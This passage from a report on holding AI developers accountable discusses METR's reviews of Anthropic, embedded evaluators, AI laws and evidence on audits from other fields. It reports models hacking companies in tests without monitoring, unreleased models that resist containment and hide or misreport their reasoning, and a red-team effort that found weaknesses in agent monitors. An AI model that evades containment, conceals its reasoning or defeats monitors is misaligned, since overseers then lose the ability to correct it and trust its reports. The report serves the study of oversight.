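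METR's later work was much more thorough. Between August 12 and October 29, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time evaluators examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

| METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 | What METR could see | Conclusion |
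|---|---|---|
| May: automated research, February report | The report and some other non-public material | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| October: misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report | Risk low, mainly because of limited capabilities |
| November: automated research, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |
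| November: speed of AI progress at Anthropic | Staff and internal data over eleven weeks | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

The third row matters most for accountability. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A threshold triggers a response only once someone decides that a model has crossed it, and Anthropic makes that decision itself. An outside reviewer can only make the decision harder to postpone.

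Deeper access for reviewers also left the public with less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported few redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

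In all three risk reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. Anthropic may have been right each time. But because they agreed, nobody outside the company has seen what it would do if METR judged a risk unacceptable, which would be the real test of whether these reviews hold it accountable.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through the kind of access customers have. Such tests can't show which safeguards a company turns on for its own staff. Gioino reports that when Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests, the models were running without the monitoring and classifiers used on the public versions.

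Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. The evaluators would examine:

- whether monitors cover the important work of the company's AI agents, flag harmful behaviour, and pass flags to people who review them properly;
- what restrictions the company places on its agents, and whether the agents can get around them;
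- whether models show signs of deception or cheating at any stage from training onwards.

The first item covers both the monitor and the people who respond to it. An evaluator with this remit could have asked why OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking evaluation continue in June. The agreed terms of the Hugging Face investigation did not include that question.

The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. A named senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would have to publish which recommendations it accepted and how it would carry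 them out. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious unresolved concerns to go to a government body as the practice matures.

This would add escalation and outside scrutiny, but the evaluators could still not stop a training run. The company would keep that power unless a government took it on, and few governments now have anyone who could use it well.

A small trial suggests that outside review can improve a safety tool. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitors for internal agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. The trial covered only part of one company's monitoring, and it can't show how much the findings reduced risk, because that depends on the repairs.

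Secrecy is a serious objection because evaluators working in a company's office will see things unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before joining a competitor. However, a company that supervises its evaluators learns what they are looking for. Companies may also fear that evaluators will uncover misconduct that a court could later force them to disclose. Clear rules on publication would help, but some of the fear is justified, because evaluators must be able to uncover embarrassing information to be of much use.

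The main burden of outside assessments is staff time. Charnock and colleagues accept that assessments could slow or displace other work, and propose standard contracts and a company employee to coordinate each assessment. A team the size of METR's would cost very little compared with a frontier training run. Delays could be a far greater burden if researchers had to wait for an answer before starting an experiment, but the proposal doesn't require this.

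Independence is harder to secure. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only the access Anthropic chooses to give it. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

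Anthropic's arrangement partly answers this objection. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, and names other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and that the company can't veto their findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. But no law prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement, whereas bank supervisors, whom its chief executive has cited as a precedent, don't need the bank's permission.

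METR's reports have been more critical than one would expect from an auditor that serves the interests of the companies it reviews. But METR still depends on companies' goodwill, as its investigators acknowledged after the Hugging Face breach.

Better access also can't make up for weak methods. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that AI companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. It is hard to tell whether a model does well on alignment tests because it is safe or because training taught it to do well on them. Employees have this problem too, so an outside evaluator with the same access would still face it.

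### What staff told a reporter

Staff already have the access that outside evaluators want. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources described unreleased models that are hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

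OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security. It also said keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face breach supports that point, since the model behind most of it was never meant for release.

This testimony is good evidence that people close to the work are worried and that the companies are arguing over what to do. We can't tell from it how many employees share the worry, because worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. It also doesn't include a specific warning that an executive overruled. Mills quotes people anonymously, and nobody outside the companies can test the unreleased models to check what they say about them. The companies are also holding some models back, which could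 be a sign that internal warnings are having an effect.

### Naming companies, ordering audits and sending inspectors

Other fields offer better evidence on whether outside pressure changes behaviour. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

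In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test a few months later and added two companies that the first audit hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
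| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months and improved substantially. The study doesn't show that named companies improved more than unnamed ones, though people often cite it for that, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time. Those two might also have improved, from an even worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect, so some of their gain may not have carried over to other photographs.

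Still, three large improvements in a few months are hard to attribute to chance, and no law required them. The audit combined an evaluation with public embarrassment. No company received its results in private, so the study can't separate the effect of the information from that of the publicity.

The evidence for publicity is stronger in workplace safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a set amount. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened near workplaces with fines just above and just below that amount. One press release improved compliance at other local workplaces in the same industry by about as much as 210 inspections would have. Employers seemed to fear similar publicity. AI has few large developers, and almost any serious incident already makes the news, so a press release would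 probably add less.

A law can require an audit without putting much pressure on organizations to act on the findings. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary comparing the rates at which the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If a tool selected 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, for example, the summary would list a ratio of 0.6 for women.

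Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding a bad result.

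The law sets fines of up to $1,500 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, but it doesn't require an employer to fix or abandon a biased tool. Publishing a poor ratio could also help someone sue for discrimination under other laws. An employer with a bad result may therefore be safer deciding that the law doesn't apply. Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller found in 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

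California's workplace inspections come closest to a test of accountability without a new tool. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's safety agency randomly chose workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but that the agency didn't pick. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The study found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

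The figures came from injury claims, so employers could have appeared to improve by discouraging workers from reporting injuries. But workers are most likely to leave out minor injuries, which would raise the average cost of a reported injury. That average fell by about 18 per cent, although the estimate is rough. Random selection makes the main result more convincing than any comparison of AI companies so far.

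An inspection does more than hold an employer accountable, because the inspector may also point out a hazard the employer had missed. The study also didn't vary the safety equipment, so while it shows that scrutiny can reduce harm with the tools a workplace already has, it doesn't show that scrutiny makes those tools more valuable.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later study, comes closer to that question. It found that randomly assigned federal inspections each prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years. It also estimated that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many by using better predictions to choose where to inspect, though nobody has tried this. Here the prediction tool and the inspector's legal authority are complements, because a prediction prevents no injuries until someone visits the workplace.

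Problems with AI models can be harder to identify and fix than hazards in these workplaces. An inspector can see that a machine lacks a guard and order the employer to fit one, and another inspector would probably agree. Two evaluators may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, and neither may know how to fix the problem. Scrutiny should therefore work best on the parts of AI safety that are easiest to check and correct, such as whether a monitor is switched on and whether anyone answered its last alert.

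### What the law requires

Current rules mostly make companies write down their procedures, follow them and report failures.

| Rule | When it applies | Who must act on a bad result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The developer, under its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | The developer, under its own framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
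| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The developer; the European Commission can also order it to restrict or withdraw a model | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | First deadlines on December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | The announced deadlines name nobody | None, because the commitments are voluntary |

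SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a voluntary promise can violate the law. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't stop a company from weakening its promises if it follows this process, so it would have allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

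California developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. The office doesn't issue licenses and can't order a company to stop a training run. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, which can be up to $1 million, less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company these duties cover.

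The law also protects employees who assess safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must give these employees a way to report anonymously and update them monthly on what the company is doing about their concern. The protection doesn't cover telling a reporter, so the people who spoke to Mills would have been better protected if they had gone to the attorney general, provided their concerns met the law's definition of a danger.

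New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee those companies. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a bad test result would have had a direct legal consequence. The governor and legislators dropped this ban from the final agreement.

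The European rules go furthest. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice is a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, to assign responsibility for those risks within the company, and normally to use independent external evaluators. The company chooses the criteria for an acceptable risk, but the Commission can challenge the result. The largest possible fine is about 11 days of revenue for a big developer. An order to withdraw a model could cost much more, and is the only penalty in the table comparable to the cost of delaying a release.

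Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law. The other states have no such requirement. An annual audit would catch a company that never wrote an escalation procedure, but it might happen long after staff had ignored an alert.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September, also relies on auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest that distorted pollution readings in Gujarat. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due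 until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before there are agreed standards for what they should check.
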